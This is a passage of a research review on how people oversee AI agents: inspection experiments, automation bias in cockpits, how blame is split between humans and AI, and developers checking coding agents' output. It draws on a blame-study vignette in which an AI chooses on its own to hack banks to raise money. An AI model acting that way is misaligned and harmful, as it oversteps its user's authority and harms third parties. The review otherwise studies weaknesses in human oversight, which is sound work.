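Even if the drop is real, the study can't show that having a teammate caused it. Students in the team condition read that they were on a team and saw a picture of Panda on the screen. But they also worked through 240 pictures with perfect marks, which gave them little practice at finding unmarked defects, and the red marks themselves may have drawn their eyes away from the rest of the board. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed a group that got the same marks from "inspection software". Another group that got them from a person would have tested whether it matters that the partner is a machine.

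The robot was also useful. If the students left its correct marks in place, each pair found about 94 of the 96 defects (98%), while people working alone found roughly 80%. If the students had paid full attention, each pair would have found one more defect.

An earlier experiment did include a human partner. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), in *Social Loafing with Robots*, asked people to fill gift bags with cotton balls of particular colors. Each person did this once while a partner worked separately and once with the partner, filling a shared box. The partner was a person for some and a robot for others. Sharing the task with either partner made no difference to how many bags people filled or how many they got wrong. However, people reported putting in the least effort when sharing with the robot.

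This is only weak evidence against the circuit-board result. Participants thought the robot performed worse than the human partner, which gave them less reason to reduce their own effort. A count of finished bags measures how fast people work, so their attention could easily lapse without affecting the count.

### Double checks between people

People sometimes check less when their partner is human, too. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments on double inspection with images that resembled mammograms. Participants searched 320 images for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among Fs. One image in ten contained an E, and a colored frame warned people who took too long. Each experiment had three groups of about 20 people. One group worked alone, one believed they were the first of two inspectors, and one believed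 they were the second.

In the "blinded" experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Neither inspector put in less effort than people working alone. A person working alone found 40% of the targets. Two people who each find 40% independently should together find

1 − 0.6² = 64%

and the pairs in fact found 71%. Knowing that somebody else is also checking did no visible harm.

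In the "nonblinded" experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were perfect for three-quarters of the task and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked.

| Average per person | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Share of image inspected | 89% | 91% | 87% |
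| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| False alarms in the whole task | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time inspecting than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone. The clearest change was that people who could see a reliable partner's marks rarely added false alarms of their own, perhaps because they had become more reluctant to disagree.

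The robot and the human partner failed in different ways, so comparing this result with the circuit-board one doesn't show that people relax behind robots but not behind people. When Panda began to miss defects, it still marked 19 of 24, so its lapse was hard to notice. The human partner's marks disappeared completely, and second inspectors responded by searching slightly more of each image. An AI agent that gets a little worse after an update fails more like Panda.

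Cymek reviews earlier studies that found people slacking behind a human partner. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, people checked a document for errors after somebody else had checked it. When the first reviewer was highly reliable, the second spent less time and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first reviewer was less reliable. The experiment involved no machine, and of all the inspection experiments it is the closest to a manager approving a memo.

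People may slack more when they have several jobs to do. In a simulated chemical plant, Cymek and Manzey (2022) gave people quality control along with two other jobs. Second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's ratings checked far less than people working alone, and did not put the effort they saved into their other jobs. When the ratings were hidden, second inspectors checked as much as people working alone. Cymek suspects that the 2024 experiments found a weaker effect because participants had only one job, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

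In another study from Cymek's review, Bertović (2016) told some second inspectors that a highly experienced colleague had gone first, and told others only that another person had. The two groups found about as many flaws as each other. The first inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, so the partner's visible errors seem to have mattered more than the description.

In the managers' experiment, the AI employee's supposed six months on the team may have made its drafts seem trustworthy. But every manager was given a faulty draft. If Bertović's result carries over, the errors they found should have corrected that impression, and something other than learned trust would have to explain the drop in accuracy. However, a single finding of no difference is weak support for that conclusion.

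### Second crew members and accountability in the cockpit

Psychologists working with NASA in the 1990s measured how much an automated aid reduced people's vigilance, then tried several remedies. In Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to the agency, 80 students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

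The aid failed to announce six events out of 100. Students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.2. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed about four of the six, although the correct reading was on the screen. Researchers call missing an unannounced event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 without it.

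Nobody had described this aid as a teammate, but the students who agreed most strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. This fits the idea that people check less when they feel less responsible, and it suggests that software without a name or title can have this effect. But the students answered the question after flying, so some may have been excusing mistakes they had already noticed. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, which suggests ordinary trust as another explanation.

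In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs and found no difference in either kind of error, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. Neither telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made a clear difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but left omission errors unchanged.

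A second person helped in the mammogram task but not in the cockpit, most likely because the inspectors each searched the images for themselves, whereas the pilot and co-pilot were both waiting for the same aid to alert them. The 64% calculation holds only if the two people's mistakes are independent. A second person adds much less when both people overlook an event because the aid didn't flag it. A manager who asks a colleague to look over an AI agent's memo may gain little if the colleague also starts from the memo.

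Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientiousness might well explain both the feeling and the behavior. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that holding students accountable for accuracy or for overall performance reduced automation bias.

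In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only when they were not accountable for their performance.

The view that job titles weaken oversight assumes that people check less when they feel less answerable. These results give that assumption some support, mostly from students. The results from the pilots indicate that a person can be formally accountable without feeling accountable, and that how much people check may depend on the feeling.

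### People reviewing a language model's answers

Unlike a cockpit aid, a language model can sound like a person. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats human-like language as the most fundamental way these models lead people to rely on them too much. To test that, a researcher has to change how human the model seems while keeping its answers equally accurate.

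*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied 199 online participants. Each answered six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. A chatbot had already answered every question, and three of its six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

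When the chatbot was wrong, the friendly style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it. For somebody with a 50% chance of agreeing, that means a rise to about 67%. The style did not significantly reduce accuracy, perhaps because each question had four options and a person who rejects one wrong answer can still choose another. It also did not significantly change how often people questioned the chatbot further or consulted other AI sources. So there is some evidence that a friendly style makes people agree more, but no evidence that it makes them check less.

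The evidence on agreement is also weak. Yazan and colleagues tested whether warmth affected several outcomes, and the p-value for agreement when the chatbot was wrong was 0.03. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it just missed statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people more agreeable.

Whether people checked depended far more on who they were. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to consult other AI sources. If checking is largely a habit, a friendlier chatbot or a new job title can change the behavior only of people who check some of the time.

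A friendly tone is different from a job title, and a name may have little effect by itself. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight AI agent designs that varied whether the name, picture and way of speaking were human or machine-like. Changing only the name, from "bot#15789" to one such as David, did not make the agent seem more human. An agent with a human name, a photo and a human way of speaking did seem more human than one with none of these, but this doesn't show whether people checked its work. *What's in a Name?* (2026) is more relevant to titles because it compares AI in the role of a teammate, a support or a tool, but it studies whether people accept the AI rather than whether they catch its mistakes.

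Experiments that vary the effort needed to correct an error have found more direct effects on error-catching. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had people review an AI system's suggestions. Some only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Since they only had to type after finding an error, some of them probably noticed mistakes and let them go. A firm that wants its staff to report an agent's errors might therefore start by reducing the work that reporting takes.

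Beck and colleagues also found that people's existing attitudes toward AI were the best predictor of their performance, and that skeptics caught more errors. Giving an AI a job title could affect performance by changing those attitudes, but the researchers didn't test job titles.

People are also more likely to accept an answer that appears reliable, even when it is wrong. In the quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel*, AI advice rarely led teams to abandon a correct answer, but it did so more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong one. Conversely, in a 2025 experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, people followed wrong answers less often when the model's explanation contradicted itself.

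None of this means that people usually accept AI output without checking it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used AI to help check whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right. The AI corrected more of their errors than it caused, and people with the AI generally did better than people or the AI alone.

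People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people reviewing a coding agent's work were often very confident while missing hidden defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing agents. The interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their judgments meaningfully more accurate. Speed can also mislead observers because, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out, a person who accepts an answer quickly may trust the model or may just be short of time.

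An unpublished trial should help show how much an AI's good record affects whether leaders follow its advice. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, recruited 102 people with leadership responsibility and gave half of them helpful AI advice on two business cases. Everyone then got bad advice on a third case, in which the AI recommended spending another $10 million on a failing project because the company had already spent $90 million. If the leaders who had received good advice followed the bad advice more often than the others, a short record of good advice was enough to mislead them. Data collection has finished, but the study's registry entry gives no results yet. With only about half of the 200 leaders Rønning had hoped to recruit, the study could miss even a fairly large effect.

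### How much is left for the label to explain

Reliability, workload and effort generally explain why people check less better than an agent label does. People have missed errors when relying on a human reviewer, a robot arm or a row of messages on a screen, and the effect didn't depend on a job title. The effect sizes also support this view. In the managers' experiment, the AI-employee label lowered the share of errors caught by about 7 percentage points, and only in firms that put agents on the organizational chart. Working after Panda, the robot arm, lowered it by about 19 points, and using the cockpit aid lowered it by nearly 40. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a reliable partner can clearly reduce vigilance a lot without a label.

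Labeling AI as an agent may still make weak oversight worse, even if it doesn't create the problem. The inspection experiments can't rule this out, because none of them kept the partner's marks the same and changed only its description from a machine to a colleague. The proposed mechanism is also still possible, since the students in the cockpit study who handed responsibility to the aid did worse.

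An experiment could test both views by varying the label and the error rate. Some people would review work from "inspection software" and others would review identical work from an "AI inspector" with a name and a boss. In each group, the partner would be right either 95% or 70% of the time. If the "AI inspector" label makes people expect good work, its effect should fade as they find errors, as the effect of describing a colleague as experienced seems to have faded in Bertović's study. If the label makes people feel that errors are someone else's responsibility, they should keep missing more errors than the software group even when they know the inspector is unreliable.

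## Who is held responsible when work done with AI goes wrong

Suppose an AI agent recommends paying a supplier twice for one delivery, a manager clicks "approve", and an auditor finds the duplicate payment three months later. People who think that giving AI agents job titles weakens oversight assume that a title shifts some of the responsibility for this mistake from the manager to the software.

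Psychologists have run many experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines, and the results seem to conflict. In some, people blame an AI system more, and its user less, when the system decides more for itself. In others, people hold a worker more responsible when the worker's partner is an AI system rather than another person.

### When an AI system decides more for itself

In the bank-hacking story, participants saw the user as the main cause when he had ordered the hacking, and the AI as the main cause when he had only asked it to "generate money quickly". Carro and Lagnado also had participants rate each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame the AI more without blaming the user less. Average blame for the user fell from 87 when he ordered the hacking to 50 when the AI chose it, while blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74.

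Participants put some blame on the user in every version. In the version where the AI also chose the goal, he had asked for nothing and had only told the system about his political plans and his hope of raising money for a campaign. Participants still gave him a blame rating of 49, almost the same as in the version where he asked for money. With just over 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference between the two, but probably not a large one.

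Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. A person who hacked banks on an AI's orders received a blame score of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a person's orders. People seem to excuse an AI system for following orders much more readily than they excuse a human. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because a human is freer to refuse.

Blame for the user also fell when the story involved more parties. In one experiment, the AI's developer had failed to do proper security tests, and the user's blame rating was about 36 instead of 50. This version also said that he had left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. One might expect that detail to increase the blame. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out.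 The user's blame rating dropped to 28, although he had still asked only for money.

The people who read these longer stories took part in separate experiments and were several years older on average, so these comparisons are less reliable than those within one experiment. If the pattern is real, a firm might make its managers feel less responsible just by describing its invoice software as three cooperating agents, even if none of them had a human name.

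### Whether a humanlike AI takes blame away from people

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies on names and personalities in AI systems. The results only partly support the idea, suggested by the title, that people escape blame when an AI system seems to have a mind.

In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI system that had put high-status people first in line for vaccines or had censored important news. Some participants read a humanlike description of the system. The vaccine AI, for example, was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Participants then rated how much each party was at fault, from 1 to 7. The humanlike description raised the AI's rating from 2.4 to 3.0, but there was no sign that it reduced blame for people. The ratings for the programmers, the company and the government rose by 0.2 to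 0.4 points, though these changes were not statistically significant.

The result was different when another 101 people read about an AI system that showed violent videos to a three-year-old and had to divide 100% of the responsibility among five parties. Giving the AI a name, a hobby and the ability to "make intentional decisions" raised its share from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. But because the total was fixed, any rise in the AI's share had to lower another party's. Both changes are also significant only in a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give p-values of about 0.09.

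The company's AI management team, which shared the final decision on whether videos were safe for children, was the party most like a manager in accounts payable. Its share of the responsibility was 31% without the humanlike description of the AI and 30% with it, and the programmers' share rose slightly. So even in this experiment, the people closest to the decision were not held noticeably less responsible when the AI was described as humanlike.

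Joo found a similar pattern in a survey of 180 people, who also divided 100% of the responsibility. Those who saw more of a mind in an AI system gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. Joo advises caution because the results depend on how the studies measured blame. Carro and Lagnado still cite the paper as showing that seeing a mind in AI diminishes human accountability, but the experiment with separate ratings doesn't support a claim that strong.

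The managers' experiment has the same problem, because each manager divided 100 points of responsibility among the parties. If the AI-employee label made the AI seem more responsible, managers had to give someone else fewer points. They could have taken those points from their team or the organization's leaders instead of from themselves. But a version with a separate scale for each party would show whether managers feel less responsible or only see the AI as more responsible.

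### What the word "AI" adds to a tool

People may assign responsibility even to a device they regard as a tool if they think it contains AI. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave warnings, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on scales from −100 to 100.

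When the car crashed, participants held the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active than if it was inactive, and held the assistant 47 points more responsible. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants were also more willing to give the AI credit than blame, rating an active assistant 86 points more responsible when the car avoided a crash.

The researchers then gave the crash stories to another 194 people without the AI label. These participants did not rate the device as more responsible when it was active. The driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points when the device was active, which Longin and colleagues report as not significant. But this sample was much smaller, and the drop is not clearly different from the 28-point drop with the AI label. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the word "AI" makes people hold a machine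 responsible, but weaker evidence that it makes them hold the human less responsible.

Participants in both versions strongly agreed that the device was a tool. If a firm renamed an AI system from "Heath Ledger" to "the AI invoice tool", staff might therefore still blame it for mistakes.

### When the alternative to AI is a human partner

In the lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, two partners at a bank process loan applications together. One partner is "an Artificial Intelligence system" for some participants and a human colleague for others. An internal investigation later traces an error to the team. Participants aren't told which partner caused it, and they use a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two.

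| Who the participant judges | The team's error | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 48 | 41 |
| Another employee | Falsified financial information | about 65 | 51 |
| Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| Themselves | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 59 | 48 |
| Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 |
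| Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 56 | 45 |

The human's share of responsibility was higher with an AI partner in all four studies. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which leaves more room for choices that favor the expected result. But the studies had 1,801 participants in total, and in three of the four, chance alone would produce differences this large less than one time in a thousand. A bigger concern is that all four used much the same story about a bank.

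In the first row, participants accepted more responsibility than they would have with a human partner, but they gave themselves 48 points and left slightly more than half to the AI. So these results don't mean that people always take most of the responsibility when they work with AI.

The last two rows come from a single study and concern the gap between how responsible people feel and how responsible others hold them. With an AI partner, participants gave another employee 64 points but themselves 56. If offices work the same way, a finance director will hold the manager more responsible for a duplicate payment than the manager feels. But the gap was about as large with a human partner (55 and 45), so AI did not create or widen it.

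### Why people put responsibility on the human

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see AI as less free to choose what it does, because it works within limits that humans set. In the study with falsified information and wrong file numbers, participants also used sliders to say which partner had more autonomy. Having an AI partner raised the human's autonomy score by 17.6 points. Each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 extra points of responsibility, so the part of the effect that runs through autonomy is

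17.6 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 points

In that study, perceived autonomy accounts for a little under half of the total effect of about 12.2 points.

Even that half is uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, on a similar slider between the same two partners. Someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the human might have moved the autonomy slider the same way to be consistent.

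In a different study, participants rated how much of a mind the partner had, including whether it could tell right from wrong and make plans. The AI was rated lower than the human, but this difference did not explain participants' judgments of responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that autonomy matters and mind perception does not. That may be right, but they did not measure both in the same study. Participants also compared the two partners on autonomy but rated only one partner on mind, which could have made autonomy look more important than it is.

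*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) examined a similar situation in a game played for money. Each of 48 people played ten rounds with a human, ten with a small robot and ten with a computer. In each round, the player and the partner separately chose "I want more" or "I will give it over to my partner". If only one asked for more, that one got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both did, each lost 10 yen, and if neither did, neither got anything.

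The researchers told players that the average total was 500 yen, which was false. The partner asked for more in six rounds and gave way in four, in random order. A player who always asked for more would have made

4 × 100 − 6 × 10 = 340 yen

Every player therefore ended up disappointed, and could reasonably blame themselves or their partner. On 7-point scales, players rated themselves as more of a cause than a robot partner (4.7 against 3.4), but about equal to a human partner (both 4.1). This fits the lending studies, and here people were judging something that had just happened to them. Responsibility ratings followed the same pattern, but the difference between robot and human partners was not significant.

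Players who thought the robot was better at things like planning, thinking and remembering saw it as less of a cause relative to themselves (a correlation of −0.40) and as less responsible (−0.43). Kawai and colleagues suggest that a player who thinks the robot is intelligent finds it hard to believe the robot made the mistake. Players who thought the robot could feel emotions held it more responsible (0.34). The correlations for the computer were in the same directions but weaker and not significant.

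These are correlations among only 48 people, and the researchers note that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failures more than people elsewhere do. Still, the results suggest that different ways of making an AI system seem like an agent can have opposite effects on how much people blame it. A title such as "senior payments analyst" might make Heath Ledger seem too competent to have made the mistake, while a name and a hobby might make it easier to blame.

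### How both sets of findings can be true

Carro and Lagnado compared an AI system that follows orders with one that makes its own choices. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI system with a human coworker. Most people probably think an AI agent has more freedom than ordinary software and less than a human, so responsibility could shift in either direction depending on which they compare the agent with.

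A simple formula shows how. Suppose people divide responsibility in proportion to how freely each partner seems to act:

person's share = person's autonomy / (person's autonomy + partner's autonomy)

The scores below are invented, and the person's own autonomy is always 80.

| Partner | Partner's autonomy | Person's share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Software that follows instructions | 10 | 89% |
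| AI agent that chooses its own means | 40 | 67% |
| Human colleague | 80 | 50% |

The person's share of responsibility rises from 50% to 67% when an AI agent replaces a human colleague, as in the lending studies, but falls from 89% to 67% when the same agent replaces simple software, as in the hacking story.

The managers' experiment compared an AI employee with an AI tool. If a job title makes the system seem more autonomous, the formula predicts that the manager will feel less responsible. The change in firms that put agents on the organization chart was in that direction. The formula also predicts that the manager will feel more responsible for the AI employee's work than for a human subordinate's.

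Autonomy can't explain all of the results, however. The formula predicts that the user's blame will fall again when the AI chooses the goal as well as the means, but it didn't. The formula also doesn't easily explain why participants blamed the hacking AI more than the user, since most people presumably think the user was freer.

A likely reason is that participants in the hacking story knew who had chosen the crime. People mostly blame the wrongdoer when they know who it is, and the AI chose to hack in both of those versions. In the lending stories nobody knows who made the mistake, so people rely on general ideas about what AI systems and employees are free to do. This may also explain why seeing a mind in an AI system led to more blame in Joo's studies, where the AI had clearly caused the harm, while players who thought the robot was intelligent blamed it less for a result that either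 side could have caused.

Intention is another possible explanation, since only the user who ordered the hacking meant to break the law. In an earlier version of the experiment, Carro and Lagnado asked participants to explain their ratings, and 26% of the responses referred to intent or foreseeability and 20% to autonomy. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to keep the user's intentions the same and vary whether the partner is a simple program, an AI agent or a person. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest a related test of whether their result reverses when the AI has broad authority of its own.

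Accounts payable also differs from these stories because the manager's main job is to catch Heath Ledger's mistakes. None of the experiments included a person who had reviewed and approved an AI system's work. After a duplicate payment, the records would usually show that the memo missed the earlier invoice and that the manager signed anyway. People might blame the software for the error and the manager for letting it through, without blaming either one less.

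If responsibility depends on how much autonomy an AI system has, what the firm allows Heath Ledger to do should matter more than what the firm calls it. Letting the system release payments under $500 without a signature would let it decide whether those payments are made. Calling it an employee while the manager still signs every payment might affect responsibility much less.

### Whether a weaker sense of control changes what people do

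Participants in the blame experiments already knew that something had gone wrong, whereas a manager decides whether to open an invoice before knowing whether it contains an error, and may not be thinking about blame. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a conceptual article, argues that people who see too much agency in AI may tell themselves that "the system decided" and follow its advice without scrutiny. The case against AI job titles depends on this claim, but the blame experiments don't test it because they measure only what people say about responsibility.

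Research on robots comes closer because some of it measures what people feel and what they do at the same time. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results the "sense of agency". In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), 30 people played a game with Cozmo, a small toy-like robot. A balloon on a screen grew toward a pin, and the player could stop it by tapping a cube. Players lost points for stopping the balloon, but fewer the longer they waited, and they lost the most if it burst. In half the rounds, the robot was in sleep mode. In the other half, it could also stop the balloon, and when it did, the player lost no points.

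After each round, players rated their control over the result from 1 to 8. When they had stopped the balloon themselves, their average rating was slightly lower in rounds with the robot (6.2) than in rounds they played alone (6.5), even though the robot had done nothing.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the robot with an old air pump that sometimes broke down, which also stopped the balloon without a loss to the player. Players' sense of control was 5.8 with a new pump and 5.7 with the faulty one, not a significant difference. A third experiment found that a robot and a human partner reduced the sense of control by similar amounts. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control when they see the other party as acting intentionally. This is plausible, but the robot and the pump were tested with different players, and the drop of 0.3 with the robot is not obviously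 different from the drop of 0.1 with the pump.

The players' behavior does not appear to depend on how much in control they felt. They felt less in control beside the robot than when they were alone but stopped the balloon at the same size, while beside the faulty pump they stopped it earlier even though they felt about as much in control as before.

That comparison covers only the balloons that players stopped, however, and the ones that burst suggest something different. The robot was set to step in on 36 of the 60 shared rounds and to do nothing on the other 24. When it stepped in, it did so before the balloon reached the pin, so bursts should have happened only in those 24 rounds. Players let 14.3% of all shared balloons burst, an average of about 8.6 out of 60. As a share of the rounds in which nobody was going to help, that is

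8.6 / 24 ≈ 36%

When they played alone, only 21% burst. The same calculation for the other experiments gives these rough figures:

| Partner | Balloons that burst when playing alone | Balloons that burst when the partner was set to do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, first experiment | 21% | 36% |
| Faulty pump | 11% | 14% |
| Robot, third experiment | 9% | 19% |
| Human, third experiment | 8% | 20% |

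(For the pump, "alone" means playing with the new pump, which never broke down.)

Players seem to have held back hoping that the robot or the person would act, and sometimes reacted too late when their partner didn't. They had some reason to wait, because a partner's help was free, but help from the faulty pump was also free and just as likely, and players let few extra balloons burst beside it. A manager who misses a duplicate payment because the memo did not mention it makes a similar mistake, and the players' behavior suggests that having another agent around can make that mistake more likely.

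The experiment doesn't show that players waited because they felt less in control. The drop in their sense of control appeared in rounds where they did act, and in other rounds they may have waited because they expected the robot to be reliable. Stopping the balloon also depended on timing, whereas a manager checking an invoice has to read it closely enough to find an error.

The managers' experiment produced better data for this purpose because the same managers reviewed documents and divided responsibility. But they divided responsibility after the review, so if those who blamed the AI most also caught the fewest errors, they might have blamed it because they knew they had done badly. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the managers' sense of responsibility before the review.

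People who see intention in a machine may still feel involved in its work. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022) measured this feeling indirectly, using the fact that people tend to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time when they feel they caused the result. About 30 participants watched a clock while a humanoid robot pressed a key that produced a tone, and then reported when the robot had pressed it. The times they reported shifted toward the tone, as they did when participants pressed the key themselves. The shift was larger among people more inclined to see intentions in robots, as if they shared some of the robot's control.

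Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) report in *When performing actions with robots* that people felt joint agency, the sense that "we" did something, when a robot was presented to them as an intentional agent. A manager who thinks "we approved this payment" might care more about the agent's work than one who thinks "the agent approved it", or might assume that the agent has already checked it.

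## What happens in workplaces that use AI agents

Software developers were among the first people to hand whole tasks to AI agents at work, so much of the evidence from real jobs involves them. A developer who approves an agent's code has to decide how closely to read it, much like a manager approving a payment memo.

None of the studies below compares agents that have job titles with similar agents that don't. They show what people do when they oversee agents and what reasons those people give. This evidence can make one of the three views more plausible, but it can't establish which is correct.

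### How developers check an agent's code

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all but one used agents several times a week.

Much of the developers' oversight happened before the agent produced anything. They restricted what it could do (one developer kept a list of things it must never delete), worked out a plan with it, and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, but they reviewed the code at the end. The managers' experiment measured only this final review. If calling an agent an employee makes people set tighter limits beforehand, as supporters of the practice hope, the experiment could not have detected it.

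Watching more closely might not have helped much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people missed small but important errors when they read the standard display of an agent's steps.

When the developers reviewed finished code, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had then done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
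- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the answers were similar. This is risky because two AI systems can give the same wrong answer, as they sometimes did in the quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

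Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody has time to follow everything an agent does. One developer said that critiquing every step was impractical for someone who has to move fast, and another said that test results are easier to review than code. This supports the view that workload and the effort of checking weaken oversight.

The interviews also complicate the idea that people check an agent's work less because it feels like somebody else's. The developers did see it that way. One compared reading an agent's code to reading another person's handwriting, which takes longer than reading your own. Another had only a "very surface level" understanding of code they hadn't written. But they describe checking as more work rather than feeling less responsible for it, and renaming the agent a tool would not make its code quicker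 to read.

Some developers clearly felt responsible. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another said that an agent's code should be reviewed "more stringently than if it was a person" when it is added to an existing system. A third was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

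These developers are experienced, heavy users at well-funded companies, and they are describing their own habits. Those who say they read every line may not always do so. The developers also mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to review than the long-running work agents can now do.

### When the code passes its tests but is wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* shows how the shortcut of trusting test results can fail. The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. They checked the AI's output less when little was at stake, they were short of time, the task didn't interest them, or they were confident in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

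Some people deliberately checked AI output less. One student knew this was bad practice and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less. One of them, also a student, started checking again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent on six short tasks in a laboratory. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect and failed the automatic checks in two, and had a hidden defect but passed the checks in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, which could have come from an accounts department, the code had to total a member's charges, and the hidden defect was that it ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would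 have seen that the total was not zero.

People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. Most of the attempts that failed did so after the participant had done some checking:

| How far people got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Worked on code with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
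| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

(People fixed the other two defects without following this path.)

People relied on the automatic checks alone in only six attempts. In 23, they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its own code. A firm that counted how often its staff ran a check would conclude that nearly all of them were doing their job.

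People usually failed to recognize when they had missed a hidden defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the fixing.

Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. These results fit the models in which checking is worthwhile only for people who are good enough at finding errors.

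Participants found 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first three tasks. They then saw their results, and found 18 of 35 in the second half. Their checks were more relevant and they better understood what the checks showed, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect 12 out of 24 times when it came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 out of 11 times when a correct task came in between. If this is right, a single good result can be enough to make people less careful again. But the second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so this is weak evidence.

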